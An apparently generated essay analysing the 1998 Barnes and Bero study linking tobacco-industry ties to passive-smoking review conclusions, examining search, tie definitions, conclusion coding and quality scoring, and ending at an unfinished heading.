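# Tobacco-industry ties and the conclusions of passive-smoking reviews, and whether AI risk reviews can be tested the same way

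## The dispute over passive smoking and why review articles mattered

Passive smoking means breathing in smoke from other people's cigarettes, cigars or pipes, including the smoke they exhale. Researchers call this smoke secondhand smoke or environmental tobacco smoke (ETS). From the early 1980s, epidemiologists, who study patterns of disease in populations, published evidence that passive smoking caused lung cancer and other illnesses in nonsmokers. Tobacco companies disputed that evidence through the 1990s. Much of the dispute took place in review articles, in which authors summarise and judge existing studies without reporting new data.

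*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, a study of 106 such reviews by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California, appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in 1998. Of the factors Barnes and Bero measured, only authors' ties to the tobacco industry predicted their conclusions. The same method could also be applied to reviews of the risks of artificial intelligence, since AI companies employ or fund many of the people who assess those risks.

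### What the industry stood to lose

The industry could answer evidence of harm to smokers by saying that they knew the risk and chose to take it. Bystanders make no such choice, and protecting them means limiting where anyone may smoke. These limits cut sales even among smokers who don't want to quit, because people who go a whole working day without a cigarette don't make up for all the missed ones in the evening.

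Fichtenberg and Glantz (2002), in *Effect of smoke-free workplaces on smoking behaviour*, pooled 26 studies from the United States, Australia, Canada and Germany to estimate how much smoke-free workplaces reduce smoking. In totally smoke-free workplaces, the share of employees who smoked was 3.8 percentage points lower, and continuing smokers smoked about three fewer cigarettes a day. Together, these effects reduced consumption per employee by 29%, with individual studies ranging from 11% to 53%. They calculated that making all remaining indoor workplaces smoke-free would cost the tobacco industry $1.7 billion a year in American sales and £310 million a year in British sales.

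The companies had made similar estimates. Fichtenberg and Glantz report that Philip Morris privately estimated in 1992 that total consumption would drop by about 10% if every workplace went smoke-free. According to an internal memo reproduced in the State of Oklahoma's *Quotes from Internal Tobacco Industry Documents*, smokers under a total workplace ban consumed 11–15% less than average and quit at a rate 84% above average. Milder restrictions, such as designated smoking areas, had very little effect on consumption, according to the same memo. The companies would therefore have had a reason to argue for ventilation and smoking sections wherever they could not stop restrictions altogether.

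In 1978 the Roper Organization, a polling firm, advised the Tobacco Institute, the industry's American trade association, to develop and publicise "clear-cut, credible, medical evidence that passive smoking is not harmful". Bero quotes that advice in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, along with notes from a meeting of British tobacco companies in London in February 1988. At the meeting, Philip Morris proposed setting up teams of scientists in every major region of the world, with American lawyers helping to organise them. The teams would review the scientific literature or carry out new work to "keep the controversy alive". Bero co-wrote the 1998 review study and so is a party to the argument, but the documents are the companies' own. Lawsuits and a 1998 settlement forced the companies to make millions of them public.

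The tobacco industry had reason to pay for controversy because officials and courts had a series of decisions to make about smoking. American towns and states were considering laws on smoking at work. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency for workplace safety, proposed a rule on indoor air and held hearings on it. Congress heard evidence on banning smoking in commercial aircraft.

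The longest fight concerned the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences had each concluded in 1986 that passive smoking caused disease. In 1992 the EPA released a risk assessment, a formal judgement of whether a substance harms people and how badly, that classed environmental tobacco smoke as a Group A carcinogen, a known cause of cancer in humans. The industry attacked the agency's choice of studies and its statistics. According to Bero, some of the criticism was valid and the EPA improved the report in response, but the volume of comments probably delayed it. Tobacco interests then sued, and in July 1998, two months after the *JAMA* study appeared, a federal judge threw out the assessment on procedural grounds. The classification survived but remained in doubt until 2002.

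*Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality* (Law, 1993) describes an Australian court case in which the tobacco industry had to defend its advertised claim that the evidence linking passive smoking with disease was inconclusive. The court had to rule on the state of the evidence, and the industry lost.

### Why decision-makers turned to reviews

No single study could settle questions like these, because the added risk to any one bystander is small. For lung cancer, Law estimates that it is equivalent to smoking a fifth of a cigarette a day. A small study can easily miss or exaggerate an effect of that size.

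A British case from 1986 shows how relying on one study could mislead people. Researchers had found a relative risk of lung cancer of about 1.1 in non-smokers married to smokers, meaning the disease was about a tenth more common among them than among other non-smokers. But the estimate rested on 47 patients, and its confidence limits ran from 0.5 to 2.4, so the true risk could have been half that of other non-smokers or more than double it. *The Times* described the study as involving over 12,000 people and ran the headline "passive smoking: no significant danger". Peto and Doll (1986) complained in *Passive smoking* that the industry-funded Tobacco Advisory Council was using the article three days later.

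A reviewer combines many such studies. *The Health Effects of Passive Smoking* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2015) drew on meta-analyses covering 450 studies and found raised risks for eleven diseases or health problems. How far a reader can trust such a result depends a good deal on how the reviewer worked.

In a narrative review, an expert selects the studies that seem important and weighs them by judgement. Readers see the conclusion and the references, but usually cannot tell how the expert searched, or what was left out and why. In a systematic review, the reviewers fix the question first, state where they searched and which studies qualified, and apply the same criteria to everything they find. They often also combine the results statistically, which is called a meta-analysis.

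The workplace review by Fichtenberg and Glantz is a systematic review. They named the five databases they searched and said they also checked earlier reviews and the references of the papers they found. They excluded 16 studies because the workplaces were not totally smoke-free, 11 because the researchers did not report the relevant outcomes, and one because its two surveys were eight years apart. A reader who thinks partial bans should count can put those 16 studies back and see what changes. Systematic reviews can still go wrong because reviewers choose the criteria, but the reviewers have to write those criteria down.

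Very few of the 106 reviews that Barnes and Bero collected were systematic, according to the May 1998 BMJ news report *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*. Most authors could therefore decide which studies to include and how much weight to give them without explaining their choices.

People outside the field still relied on reviews. Legislators, judges and reporters did not have time to read several dozen epidemiological papers, and most lacked the training to notice that one of them rested on 47 patients. Bero notes that policymakers and clinicians turn to reviews for an accurate, up-to-date overview, and that people answering government requests for information on passive smoking often cited them. Between 1981 and 1994, the studies that American newspapers and magazines cited most often were all reviews, and the EPA's assessment was cited far more than any other.

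Reviews also appealed to companies because a new epidemiological study takes years and may produce unfavorable results, whereas a reviewer can start at once from existing papers. Reviews made up 41% of the articles in symposium proceedings on passive smoking (collections of conference papers, which the industry often funded), compared with 10% of a sample of journal articles. The industry could benefit from reviews without winning the argument. Bero points out that policy is easier to make when experts agree, so an official who found reviews on both sides had a reason to wait.

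### Conflicts of interest and the industry's research bodies

A person has a conflict of interest when something other than the truth, such as money, a career or loyalty to a cause, could sway a judgement that others rely on. The term does not imply that the judgement was swayed, and an author with a conflict may still be right. Funding bias is a tendency of research to favour the interests of whoever pays for it. It is a pattern across many studies, so nobody can diagnose it from one article.

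The statistician P. N. Lee, first author of the 1986 study with 47 patients, had published a 224-page book arguing that passive smoking posed no hazard. Law reviewed the book in 1993 and objected that it was "not an independent review by a neutral observer" and that it did not disclose Lee's consultancy for the tobacco industry. Such omissions were common, and the BMJ reported that three quarters of the 106 reviews had no funding statement.

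Scientists disagreed about whether taking tobacco money was wrong in itself. Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*, a feature from the 1990s, drew on interviews with scores of researchers. Defenders argued that tobacco grants did no harm if they came without conditions and paid for good, peer-reviewed work, and that young scientists who struggled to win federal grants needed them. Critics replied that the industry could point to even an independent researcher's work as a sign that scientists still had doubts. The two positions are compatible, because a grant may leave a scientist's methods untouched and still serve the sponsor, who decides which questions get money. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Bero gave the example of industry-funded gambling research, which tends to focus on the psychology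 and genetics of addicted gamblers.

Bero counts both companies and public health organisations as interest groups, and expects companies to play down harm and health organisations to emphasise it. Her own chapter had support from the American Cancer Society and a University of California programme on tobacco-related disease. She sees the difference between the two sides as largely one of resources, since few health groups could afford to commission research on the industry's scale.

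Much of the industry's money reached scientists through organisations whose names did not mention any company. American tobacco companies formed the first, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, in 1954; it was later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. The companies said publicly that it would fund independent research into whether smoking caused lung cancer, but internal documents show they created it for public relations, to persuade people that the hazards remained unproven. It produced literature reviews from the start, and *Public Relations, Science, and Tobacco Harm*, by Forster, Bowden and colleagues, examines those from 1954 to 1964. The council had a scientific advisory board of respected researchers, but from 1966 industry lawyers made many of the funding decisions. Between 1972 and 1991 at least $14.6 million went to "special projects". A Brown & Williamson vice president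 wrote in 1978 that some of these served to find scientists and doctors who might testify for the industry in lawsuits or before legislators.

Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988, when passive smoking had become the pressing issue. It awarded grants on two tracks. A science advisory board reviewed applications for "peer-reviewed" projects, which received about $11.2 million between 1989 and 1993. The center's board of directors, made up of tobacco executives, approved "special-reviewed" projects worth about $4.0 million. Seventy per cent of the peer-reviewed projects dealt with indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke, while almost two thirds of the special-reviewed projects concerned passive smoking. Bero infers that the companies used the peer-reviewed projects to gain credibility and draw attention to other pollutants, and the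 special-reviewed projects to get data for hearings and court cases.

The testimony at the hearings fits her reading. Six investigators with grants from the center testified to government bodies, and every statement they submitted supported the industry's position. One of the center's studies led to the conclusion that good ventilation could keep indoor air clean despite moderate smoking, and witnesses cited it against smoking restrictions. A congressional subcommittee later found that someone had altered and fabricated some of the study's data, a finding the study's author disputed.

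Data could also mislead without being fabricated. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* describes a project, with heavy and undisclosed involvement by R. J. Reynolds, that compared people's exposure to smoke at work and at home. The researchers combined workplaces that restricted smoking with those that did not, which made exposure at work look low compared with exposure at home. The industry could use this result to oppose workplace smoking restrictions.

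These bodies make authors' ties harder to trace. A scientist could truthfully acknowledge a grant from the Center for Indoor Air Research, and many readers would not have known that tobacco companies backed the center. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* (2023) recounts that the 1998 settlement between the companies and American states dissolved both organisations, and that a 2006 court ruling barred the companies from re-creating them.

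### The puzzle of 1998

By the mid-1990s, a reader who wanted to know whether passive smoking was harmful could find reviews in the medical literature giving either answer. The reviewers had access to much the same studies, although a review written in 1981 had far fewer papers to draw on than one written in 1995, and a review of heart disease covers different research from a review of lung cancer. Careless reviewing or the lower standards of publications without peer review might also have explained the split. Barnes and Bero recorded each review's date, topic, quality and peer-review status, along with its authors' ties. Of the reviews by authors with known tobacco-industry ties, 94% concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, compared with 13% of the other reviews.

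To test whether industry ties affected the conclusions of passive-smoking reviews, or to judge such a test, an investigator must first find the reviews and identify their authors' ties. The next step is to classify each review's conclusion and have assessors who do not know who wrote the review score its quality. The investigator can then calculate how strongly ties predicted conclusions. Barnes and Bero expressed this as an odds ratio, the odds of a given conclusion in one group divided by the odds in the other. An odds ratio does not show which conclusion was correct, so the investigator must establish that from the evidence on passive smoking itself. Finally, the investigator must separate the effect of the money on reviewers' judgement from the industry's choice of whom to fund, since a company can get favourable reviews by hiring people who already agree with it.

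## Finding the reviews and identifying authors' industry ties

Barnes and Bero looked for English-language reviews of passive smoking and health that appeared from 1980 to 1995. They searched MEDLINE and EMBASE, two large indexes of medical journals, and a database of symposium proceedings on passive smoking. An article qualified if its stated or implied purpose was to review the scientific evidence linking passive smoking with one or more health outcomes. They excluded articles that did not focus on health effects. That left 106 reviews, of which 31 had authors with known tobacco-industry ties and 75 did not.

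The rule about purpose left room for judgement. Few of these authors followed a formal review method, and an essay that surveys a dozen studies as part of an argument about smoking at work could be either included or excluded. If the person deciding knows who wrote the essay, that knowledge can bias the sample before anyone has classified a conclusion. Two people working separately, from copies without the authors' names, would reduce that risk, and a published list of the rejected articles would let others check their decisions.

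### Articles or authors

Barnes and Bero counted articles, so an author who wrote five reviews could appear in the sample five times. Counting articles is the right way to describe what a legislator or reporter would have found in a library. It also fits their suggested explanation for the result, which the BMJ quoted, that the industry might be "flooding the scientific literature with large numbers of review articles".

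Articles are a worse unit for testing whether people with industry ties judge the evidence differently. A consultant who presents the same conclusion at four conferences has made one judgement, but an ordinary statistical analysis treats the four papers as independent. The percentages may be about right, but the result looks more certain than it is. Thirty-one industry-affiliated reviews could be the work of 31 people or of eight, and eight people would be much weaker evidence. Barnes and Bero do not give the number of distinct authors in their abstract. Anyone with the list of reviews could check how much this matters by keeping one review per author and running the comparison again. The check should cover prolific authors on both sides, since campaigners against smoking can also publish the same conclusion repeatedly.

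A review with several authors appears to have been classified as industry-affiliated if even one of them had a tie. This rule is reasonable when the tied author did most of the writing but poor when he supplied only a single table, and readers usually cannot tell how much he contributed.

### Why the symposium proceedings mattered

According to Bero, eleven symposia on passive smoking between 1965 and 1993 led to published proceedings. Six sets of proceedings were special issues of medical journals and five were books, which a search of journal indexes could easily miss. The tobacco industry or its affiliates sponsored six of the eleven symposia, two of them without explicit acknowledgment. None of the proceedings were peer-reviewed.

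But the articles looked much like those in peer-reviewed journals, and people cited them as if they were peer-reviewed. The industry used them in publicity material and to dispute official risk assessments. In 1994 two writers, Johnston and Sullum, presented the articles as the consensus of "leading experts from around the world". An investigator who searched only for peer-reviewed reviews would therefore leave out some of the material that officials and reporters had.

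Bero, Alison Galbraith and Drummond Rennie examined the proceedings in a study that *JAMA* published in 1994. They suspected that symposium articles differed in content from journal articles, and compared all 297 symposium articles with a random sample of 100 journal articles on passive smoking. Bero reports these results in her later chapter:

| | Symposium articles | Journal articles |
|---|---|---|
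| Were reviews | 41% | 10% |
| Agreed with the industry that passive smoking is not harmful | 46% | 20% |
| Assessed health effects | 22% | 49% |
| Had industry-affiliated authors | 35% | 6% |
| Disclosed their funding | 22% | 60% |

More than half of the symposium articles that agreed with the industry did not assess health effects. Of all the articles, 46% agreed and only 22% assessed health effects, so at least 24% agreed without assessing them. Bero adds that symposium articles were more likely to cover subjects that drew attention away from tobacco. The 1998 rule that reviews had to focus on health effects would have excluded many such papers.

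The 1994 study also compared symposium authors with the scientists who wrote the two official reports of 1986, from the Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences. Half of the symposium authors had industry ties, and none of the official reports' authors did. Their publication records differed less, with peer-reviewed articles making up 71% of the symposium authors' publications and 81% of the other group's. A reader who looked up a symposium speaker would often have found a fairly ordinary list of papers that didn't suggest a connection with a tobacco company.

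None of this shows whether industry ties predicted reviews' conclusions. Bero, Galbraith and Rennie compared articles by place of publication, and their journal sample contained only ten reviews. For the 1998 study, Barnes and Bero gathered reviews from both places and compared them by their authors' ties.

Without the proceedings, they would probably have had very few industry-affiliated reviews. If 6% of journal reviews had industry-affiliated authors, the same share as for journal articles in general, a search that found 80 journal reviews would yield about five industry-affiliated ones, and changing the classification of one review would shift that group's percentage by 20 points. The true share may have been higher, because a consultant can write a review quickly, but the group would almost certainly have been much smaller than 31. The share of all reviews that judged passive smoking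 not harmful, 39 of 106, would probably have fallen as well, and the literature would have looked more settled than it did to people who also read the proceedings.

Leaving out the proceedings might have changed the link between ties and conclusions little, and mainly made the estimate less precise. Barnes and Bero included peer-review status in their statistical analysis. After they adjusted for ties and the other factors, reviews without peer review had 1.3 times the odds of concluding that passive smoking is not harmful. The confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 5.4, so peer review could have had no effect or a fairly large one in either direction.

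Bero, Galbraith and Rennie had counted 122 reviews in the symposium proceedings, more than the entire 1998 sample, so many of those reviews must have failed the later study's rules. Some may have been too old, one of the symposium volumes was in Spanish, and many presumably dealt with subjects other than health. Barnes and Bero used similar rules in their 1997 study of original research, *Scientific quality of original research articles on environmental tobacco smoke*, and found only 68 symposium articles from 1980 to 1994 that met their criteria.

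Barnes and Bero chose symposia by subject, not from a list of industry publications, and five of the eleven in the 1994 study had no industry sponsor. This weakens the objection that a special search for proceedings loads the sample with a type of publication the industry favoured. Health charities and government agencies also published outside the journals, but none of the three sources that Barnes and Bero searched was a comparable collection of their reports. Most of those reports would have added unaffiliated reviews that found harm, so their absence is unlikely to have exaggerated the contrast between affiliated and unaffiliated reviews.

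### What counted as a tie

Barnes and Bero classified a review as industry-affiliated if an author was known to have received tobacco-industry funding or taken part in activities the industry sponsored, and as unaffiliated otherwise. Because this definition concerns the author's history, a scientist who once held a tobacco-industry grant could count as affiliated even for a review that nobody funded.

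Bero blurs the distinction between industry ties and industry funding in her later account. She relabels the two groups "tobacco industry sponsored" and "not tobacco industry sponsored", and writes of reviews "funded by the tobacco industry". The 1998 study did not establish who paid for each review, and could hardly have done so when so few reviews had funding statements. Its result is about reviews by people with industry ties, some of whom may have written them without payment.

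The definition in the abstract is too brief for anyone to repeat the classification. An industry-sponsored activity might be years of consulting, an appearance for a company at a hearing, or a single talk at an industry-funded conference. In the abstract, Barnes and Bero do not give a minimum sum, list the records they checked, or say whether the tie had to come before the review. Timing matters because a grant that arrives after a review appears cannot have influenced it, and may be a response to it. They report that the people who scored quality did not know who had written the reviews, but they do not say whether whoever looked up the ties knew the reviews' conclusions.

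The 1994 figures weakly suggest that speaking at an industry-sponsored symposium was not enough to count as an industry affiliation. The industry sponsored six of the eleven symposia, but only 35% of symposium articles had industry-affiliated authors. That share would probably have been higher if speaking had been enough. However, the sponsored volumes may have been short, and the definition of affiliation may have changed by 1998.

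Identifying authors' ties also depended on what was known at the time. Whistle-blowers began circulating internal tobacco documents in the mid-1990s, but most became public only through the legal settlements of 1998. Barnes and Bero published in May of that year, so they must have classified authors largely without the records that later researchers used. Some of the 75 reviews they counted as unaffiliated may have had authors whose ties nobody had yet uncovered.

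Such ties could stay hidden for a long time. In 1970 Philip Morris bought a research laboratory in Germany and hired Ragnar Rylander, a Swedish university professor, to coordinate its work. According to Bero, Rylander's links to the industry remained secret for years while he organised scientific congresses and testified as an expert. In 2004 a fact-finding commission at the University of Geneva concluded that he had done so as a sponsored agent of the industry. An investigator classifying authors in the mid-1990s might have found only his university post, even after a careful search.

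### Why disclosure statements were not enough

Reading authors' disclosures, the easiest way to identify industry ties, would have failed in this literature. According to the BMJ, only about 26 of the 106 reviews had a funding statement, fewer than the 31 that were industry-affiliated. Even if every statement had named a tobacco company, which is very unlikely, an investigator relying on them would have put several industry-affiliated reviews in the comparison group.

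Disclosure was also rarer where industry ties were more common. In the 1994 comparison, symposium articles were about six times as likely as journal articles to have industry-affiliated authors, but only about a third as likely to disclose their funding. A missing statement does not prove that anyone hid anything, however. Reviews cost little to write, so a review may have had no funding of its own, or the editor may never have asked about it.

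In their 1997 study of original research, Barnes and Bero had themselves relied on disclosures. They recorded the funding source that each article acknowledged and found no association between that source and the article's scientific quality. But an article without an acknowledgement could have had tobacco money, other money or none, so the finding is little evidence of whether industry funding affected quality. Using what was known about the authors, as they did in 1998, took more work but could identify ties that the articles left out.

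P. N. Lee's 1992 book did not mention his tobacco-industry consultancy, as Law complained. In *Passive smoking and lung cancer*, a letter printed in the BMJ in August 1998, Lee (1998) argued that others had overstated the strength of the evidence. A note beneath his name stated that he "acts as a consultant to the tobacco industry". An investigator who relied on what each publication disclosed would record a tie for the letter but not for the book, while one who kept a file on each author would record a tie for both.

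An accurate funding statement can still leave out who managed and supervised the research. In 1995 Lee published results from the Japanese Spousal Smoking Study, which the tobacco industry had set up to challenge influential research linking passive smoking with lung cancer. The article acknowledged "financial support from several companies of the tobacco industry". Internal documents described by Bero show that Covington and Burling, an industry law firm, managed the project and that a tobacco industry scientist supervised the research. The companies did not want these people named as co-authors. They had also considered paying through the Center for Indoor Air Research as "a cover", in which case the acknowledgement might not have mentioned tobacco companies.

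The law firms Covington & Burling and Jacob & Medinger also funded research directly. Their projects covered subjects from addiction to how particles lodge in the lungs, and included reviews of the scientific literature. Anyone tracing ties therefore needs to list the intermediaries as well as the companies before checking the authors.

More recent researchers have chosen authors first and then examined their articles. In *Smoke and mirrors* (2023), a study of publications on tobacco and e-cigarettes, a panel of experts identified ten authors. The researchers profiled each author's connections with the tobacco industry, then checked how openly the author had declared them in publications from 2010 to 2021. All ten had received industry funding, directly or indirectly. This method can reveal poor declarations, but it cannot show how common industry ties are in the field, because it covers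 only ten authors picked by a panel.

Testing whether ties predict conclusions requires searching equally hard for every author's ties. Ten of the unaffiliated reviews concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and an investigator who found that surprising might well search longer for ties among their authors. Any ties found would strengthen the association, while similar ties among the other 65 reviews' authors would go unnoticed. The simplest protection is to have someone who has not seen the conclusions search a fixed list of records for each author.

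### Broad and narrow definitions

*Menthol cigarettes and smoking cessation behavior*, a 2011 review of 20 articles, used a narrow definition of industry ties. Its authors recorded a tobacco-industry association only if the affiliation printed on a study showed that one of its authors was an industry employee. They reported citing no such studies. Anyone can repeat that check in an afternoon and get the same answer, which is an advantage over searching court documents.

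The menthol review's rule counts consultants and grant holders as independent. In his 1998 letter, Lee gave his position as "Independent consultant in statistics and epidemiology". Under this rule he would have no industry association, although the note on the same page states that he has one. A narrow rule like this puts people with ties in the comparison group. If those people tend to favour the industry, the two groups' conclusions will differ less, and the investigator will underestimate the association between industry ties and conclusions.

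A broad definition of industry ties includes people whose ties hardly matter. A chemist with a Center for Indoor Air Research grant to study some other pollutant may never have spoken to anyone from a tobacco company. A speaker at one of the two symposia with unacknowledged sponsorship might not have known who was paying. If such slight ties don't affect people's conclusions, counting them will usually weaken the association too. So if ordinary mistakes in both directions were unrelated to the reviews' conclusions, they are more likely to have shrunk a contrast of 94% to 13% than to have created it.

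Circularity is more dangerous because it can create a contrast even when no reviewer has industry ties. Suppose there are 20 reviewers, none of whom has ever taken tobacco money. Ten conclude that passive smoking is harmful and ten that it is not. Eight of the second ten speak against smoking bans at public hearings, at their own expense, and none of the first ten do. An investigator who treats such testimony as an industry tie will find that all eight "affiliated" reviewers judged passive smoking not harmful, compared with two of the other twelve, or 17%. This looks a lot like the 1998 result, but only because the investigator has measured the same opinion twice, once in the testimony and once in the review.

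Barnes and Bero counted an author as tied to the tobacco industry only if the author had received industry funding or taken part in an activity the industry sponsored. Agreeing with the tobacco companies was not enough. This reduces the risk that an author's views affect the classification, but does not remove it. Companies sponsor the activities of people who are useful to them, and a scientist who argues the industry's case in public leaves more evidence for an investigator to find than one who takes a grant and says nothing. Whether the industry mostly paid people who already agreed with it is a separate problem, which would remain even with a complete record of payments.

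An investigator can use several definitions of an industry tie by recording employment, research grants, consulting fees, paid travel and testimony in separate columns, each entry with a date and the document that proves it. The investigator can then run the comparison with employees only, with everyone who took money before writing the review, and with every kind of tie. If an association between ties and conclusions appears among people with earlier, documented payments, it cannot result from counting opinions as ties. An association deserves suspicion if it appears only after the investigator adds testimony and conference talks.

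The 1998 definition also covers interests on one side only. A reviewer who worked for a cancer charity, or who had campaigned for smoke-free workplaces, would count as unaffiliated unless he also had a tobacco tie. This does not invalidate the comparison between people with tobacco-industry ties and everyone else, but some of the 75 unaffiliated reviews may have been written by people with a stake in the answer. An investigator who wanted to compare interested with disinterested reviewers would also have to record ties to health organisations and campaign groups.

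## Judging each review's conclusion and quality

Barnes and Bero also needed a conclusion and a quality score for each of the 106 reviews. Two trained assessors scored quality using a written protocol, without knowing the study's hypotheses or seeing details that identified a review's authors. The same two assessors and one of the study's authors classified the conclusions.

### Fitting conclusions into two categories

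Barnes and Bero counted 39 reviews that concluded passive smoking is not harmful. Most of the other 67 presumably concluded that it is. But a reviewer can also write that the evidence is inconclusive or that nobody has proved a link. The 1998 study's abstract includes no rule for classifying such reviews, so they could be among the 39 or the 67.

Counting reviews that called the evidence inconclusive among the 39 makes sense if the aim is to find out which reviews helped the tobacco industry, since they kept the controversy going about as well as reviews that called the smoke harmless. But "not proven" is a different claim from "not harmful". If the 39 include inconclusive reviews, anyone who quotes the 94% figure is attributing to some reviewers a claim they avoided making.

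Even a review with a definite conclusion can be easy to misclassify. In 1986 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, wrote that the observations on nonsmokers so far fitted either "an increased risk from 'passive' smoking or an absence of risk". In the next sentence it concluded that passive smoking "gives rise to some risk of cancer", based on what scientists knew about the smoke, what people absorb from it and how the effects of carcinogens vary with dose. The blog SkepDoc criticises a writer named Zion for quoting the first sentence without the second. An assessor who relied only on the first would record "inconclusive" for a review that found harm.

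Wald and Cuckle reviewed studies of nonsmokers who lived with smokers and noted that few had found a statistically significant risk of lung cancer. They warned against treating this as evidence of no risk, and estimated that about a third of lung cancers in nonsmokers living with smokers may be due to the exposure. An assessor would classify this review as "harmful" based on its conclusion, but as "not harmful" based on a tally of significant results. A very strict assessor might also hesitate to classify the conclusion as "harmful" because of the word "may".

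*Children and passive smoking* (1994) seems easy to label "harmful" because it concludes that there is "now sufficient evidence" relating children's health problems to their parents' smoking, but that conclusion covers smoking during pregnancy as well as the smoke children breathe at home and in daycare. The review is also about children, so the label doesn't cover lung cancer in adults. A reviewer who wrote about both children's health and adult lung cancer could accept one risk and doubt the other, and the review would still get a single label.

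Authors who only attack the strength of the evidence are the hardest to judge, because someone who thinks an estimate is too high may believe that the true risk is smaller or that there is none. For example, Lee, the tobacco-industry consultant, did this in his 1998 letter on lung cancer, though the letter is too late for the sample and is not a review.

Classifying such cases differently can change the percentages a great deal. Suppose that 12 of the 29 industry-affiliated reviews classed as "not harmful", and 6 of the 10 unaffiliated ones, had concluded only that nobody had proved harm. The 12 and 6 are invented, but the totals come from the 1998 study.

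| Treatment of "not proven" reviews | Industry-affiliated reviews classed as "not harmful" | Unaffiliated reviews classed as "not harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as "not harmful" | 29 of 31 (94%) | 10 of 75 (13%) |
| Count them as "harmful" | 17 of 31 (55%) | 4 of 75 (5%) |
| Leave them out | 17 of 19 (89%) | 4 of 69 (6%) |

The gap between the groups is large under every rule, but the choice of rule changes what a reader can claim about the industry-affiliated authors. In this example, 94% of their reviews did not conclude that passive smoking was harmful, but only 55% concluded that it was not harmful. If an investigator records "not proven" as a separate category, readers can try each rule themselves.

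Applying a rule inconsistently would do more damage than using a crude one. Someone who knows who wrote each review may read "not proven" as a denial from a tobacco consultant but as ordinary scientific caution from a university epidemiologist. If every review said "not proven", that person could classify all the consultants' reviews as "not harmful" and all the epidemiologists' as "harmful", creating a perfect association from identical conclusions. Writing the rule before reading the reviews, and having people apply it without knowing who wrote them, protects against this.

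### Disagreements and the author's vote

When three people choose between two categories, at least two must agree, so Barnes and Bero could have settled every disagreement by majority vote. They may instead have discussed the disputed cases. Their abstract does not give the method they used or how often the three agreed before resolving disagreements.

The usual measure of such agreement is kappa, which corrects for the matches two people would get by guessing. If two assessors each labelled 37% of the reviews "not harmful" at random, they would agree on about 53% of the reviews (0.37 × 0.37 plus 0.63 × 0.63). Kappa is the actual agreement beyond that 53%, divided by the maximum possible beyond it, 47%. Assessors who agreed on 90% of the reviews would have a kappa of 0.37/0.47, or a little under 0.8. Most researchers would call that good, but the assessors would still disagree on about 11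 of the 106 reviews.

Under a majority vote, the author's classification would have mattered only when the two blinded assessors disagreed, so the author would have decided the most ambiguous reviews. The author was also the least blinded of the three, because either Barnes or Bero would have known the study's hypothesis. Both had worked on the passive-smoking literature before and could have recognised many of the articles with the names removed.

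The author's involvement is still unlikely to have produced the main result. Suppose the author decided 11 disputed reviews, all industry-affiliated, and every one should have been classed as "harmful". The share of industry-affiliated reviews classed as "not harmful" would fall from 94% to 58%, compared with 13% for the other reviews. To remove the difference altogether, 25 of the 29 industry-affiliated reviews classed as "not harmful" would have to be in the wrong category. The author's involvement is a better reason to doubt the exact percentages than to doubt that the groups differed. Barnes and Bero could answer most of the doubt by publishing the comparison using only the two blinded assessors' labels, leaving out the reviews on which they disagreed.

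### What the quality score covered

The fullest public description of Barnes and Bero's scoring instrument is in *Systems to Rate the Strength of Scientific Evidence*. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) produced this report after Congress told it to identify good methods of rating scientific evidence. The report covers 20 systems for judging reviews and classes only Barnes and Bero's as a scale; the others are checklists or general guidance. Barnes and Bero adapted their instrument from a 1994 guide by Oxman, Cook and Guyatt on how to use review articles.

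AHRQ compared each system with 11 things a good instrument might check. "Partly" means the instrument dealt with the subject but left out something essential. The comparison shows what Barnes and Bero asked about, but does not reproduce their questions.

| Part of the review | What an instrument might check | Covered by Barnes and Bero's scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is it clear and focused? | Fully |
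| Search | Was it comprehensive, with reasons for any limits? | Partly |
| Selection | What were the criteria for including studies? | Fully |
| Treatment or exposure | What did the studies examine? | Partly |
| Outcomes | Which results did the reviewer look for? | No |
| Data extraction | How did the reviewer take data from each study? | No |
| Appraisal | Did the reviewer assess the studies' quality suitably? | Fully |
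| Synthesis | Did the reviewer combine the findings suitably? | Fully |
| Results | Is there a summary, with a measure of precision? | Partly |
| Discussion | Do the results support the conclusions? | Partly |
| Funding | Who supported the work? | Fully |

AHRQ listed the scale among five instruments for assessing reviews that were usable without major changes. It also noted that none of the 11 scales and checklists for reviews had gone through the full development procedure that measurement specialists recommend. Bero was on the project's expert advisory panel, so the endorsement is not fully independent.

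The quality score includes an item on funding disclosure, so it may partly measure industry ties, which Barnes and Bero wanted to separate from quality. A review that leaves out a funding statement presumably loses marks, and symposium articles, which more often had industry-affiliated authors, were also less likely to disclose their funding. Anyone who repeats the study should calculate the score with and without that item.

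A second difficulty is that the instrument suits systematic reviews, and the BMJ reported that very few of the 106 were systematic. An essay that doesn't describe how it searched for or selected studies would score badly on those items whatever its conclusion. If nearly all the reviews scored near the bottom, the scores would differ too little to help explain much about why the conclusions differed. Barnes and Bero found that quality did not predict conclusions once they had taken ties into account, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the reviews had ranged from poor to excellent.

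The assessors scored the reviews' quality consistently, with AHRQ giving the correlation between raters as 0.87, where 1 is perfect. A high correlation means that they ranked the reviews in much the same order, but they may have given different marks. If one assessor always scored a fifth of the scale higher than the other, the correlation would still be 1. The figure also applies only to the quality scores, and two people can agree about how well a reviewer searched but disagree about what the reviewer concluded.

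Researchers had tested a related instrument more thoroughly. In *Agreement among reviewers of review articles*, Oxman, Guyatt and colleagues (1991) had nine judges rate 36 published reviews on ten criteria. AHRQ gives their agreement as 0.71, on a different statistic that also has a maximum of 1. In a companion study, Oxman and Guyatt found that reviews had received higher scores when their authors reported using more rigorous methods. Fifteen faculty members at McMaster University also examined the instrument and were generally satisfied with it. Their main complaint was that applying it required judgement.

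### Quality is not correctness

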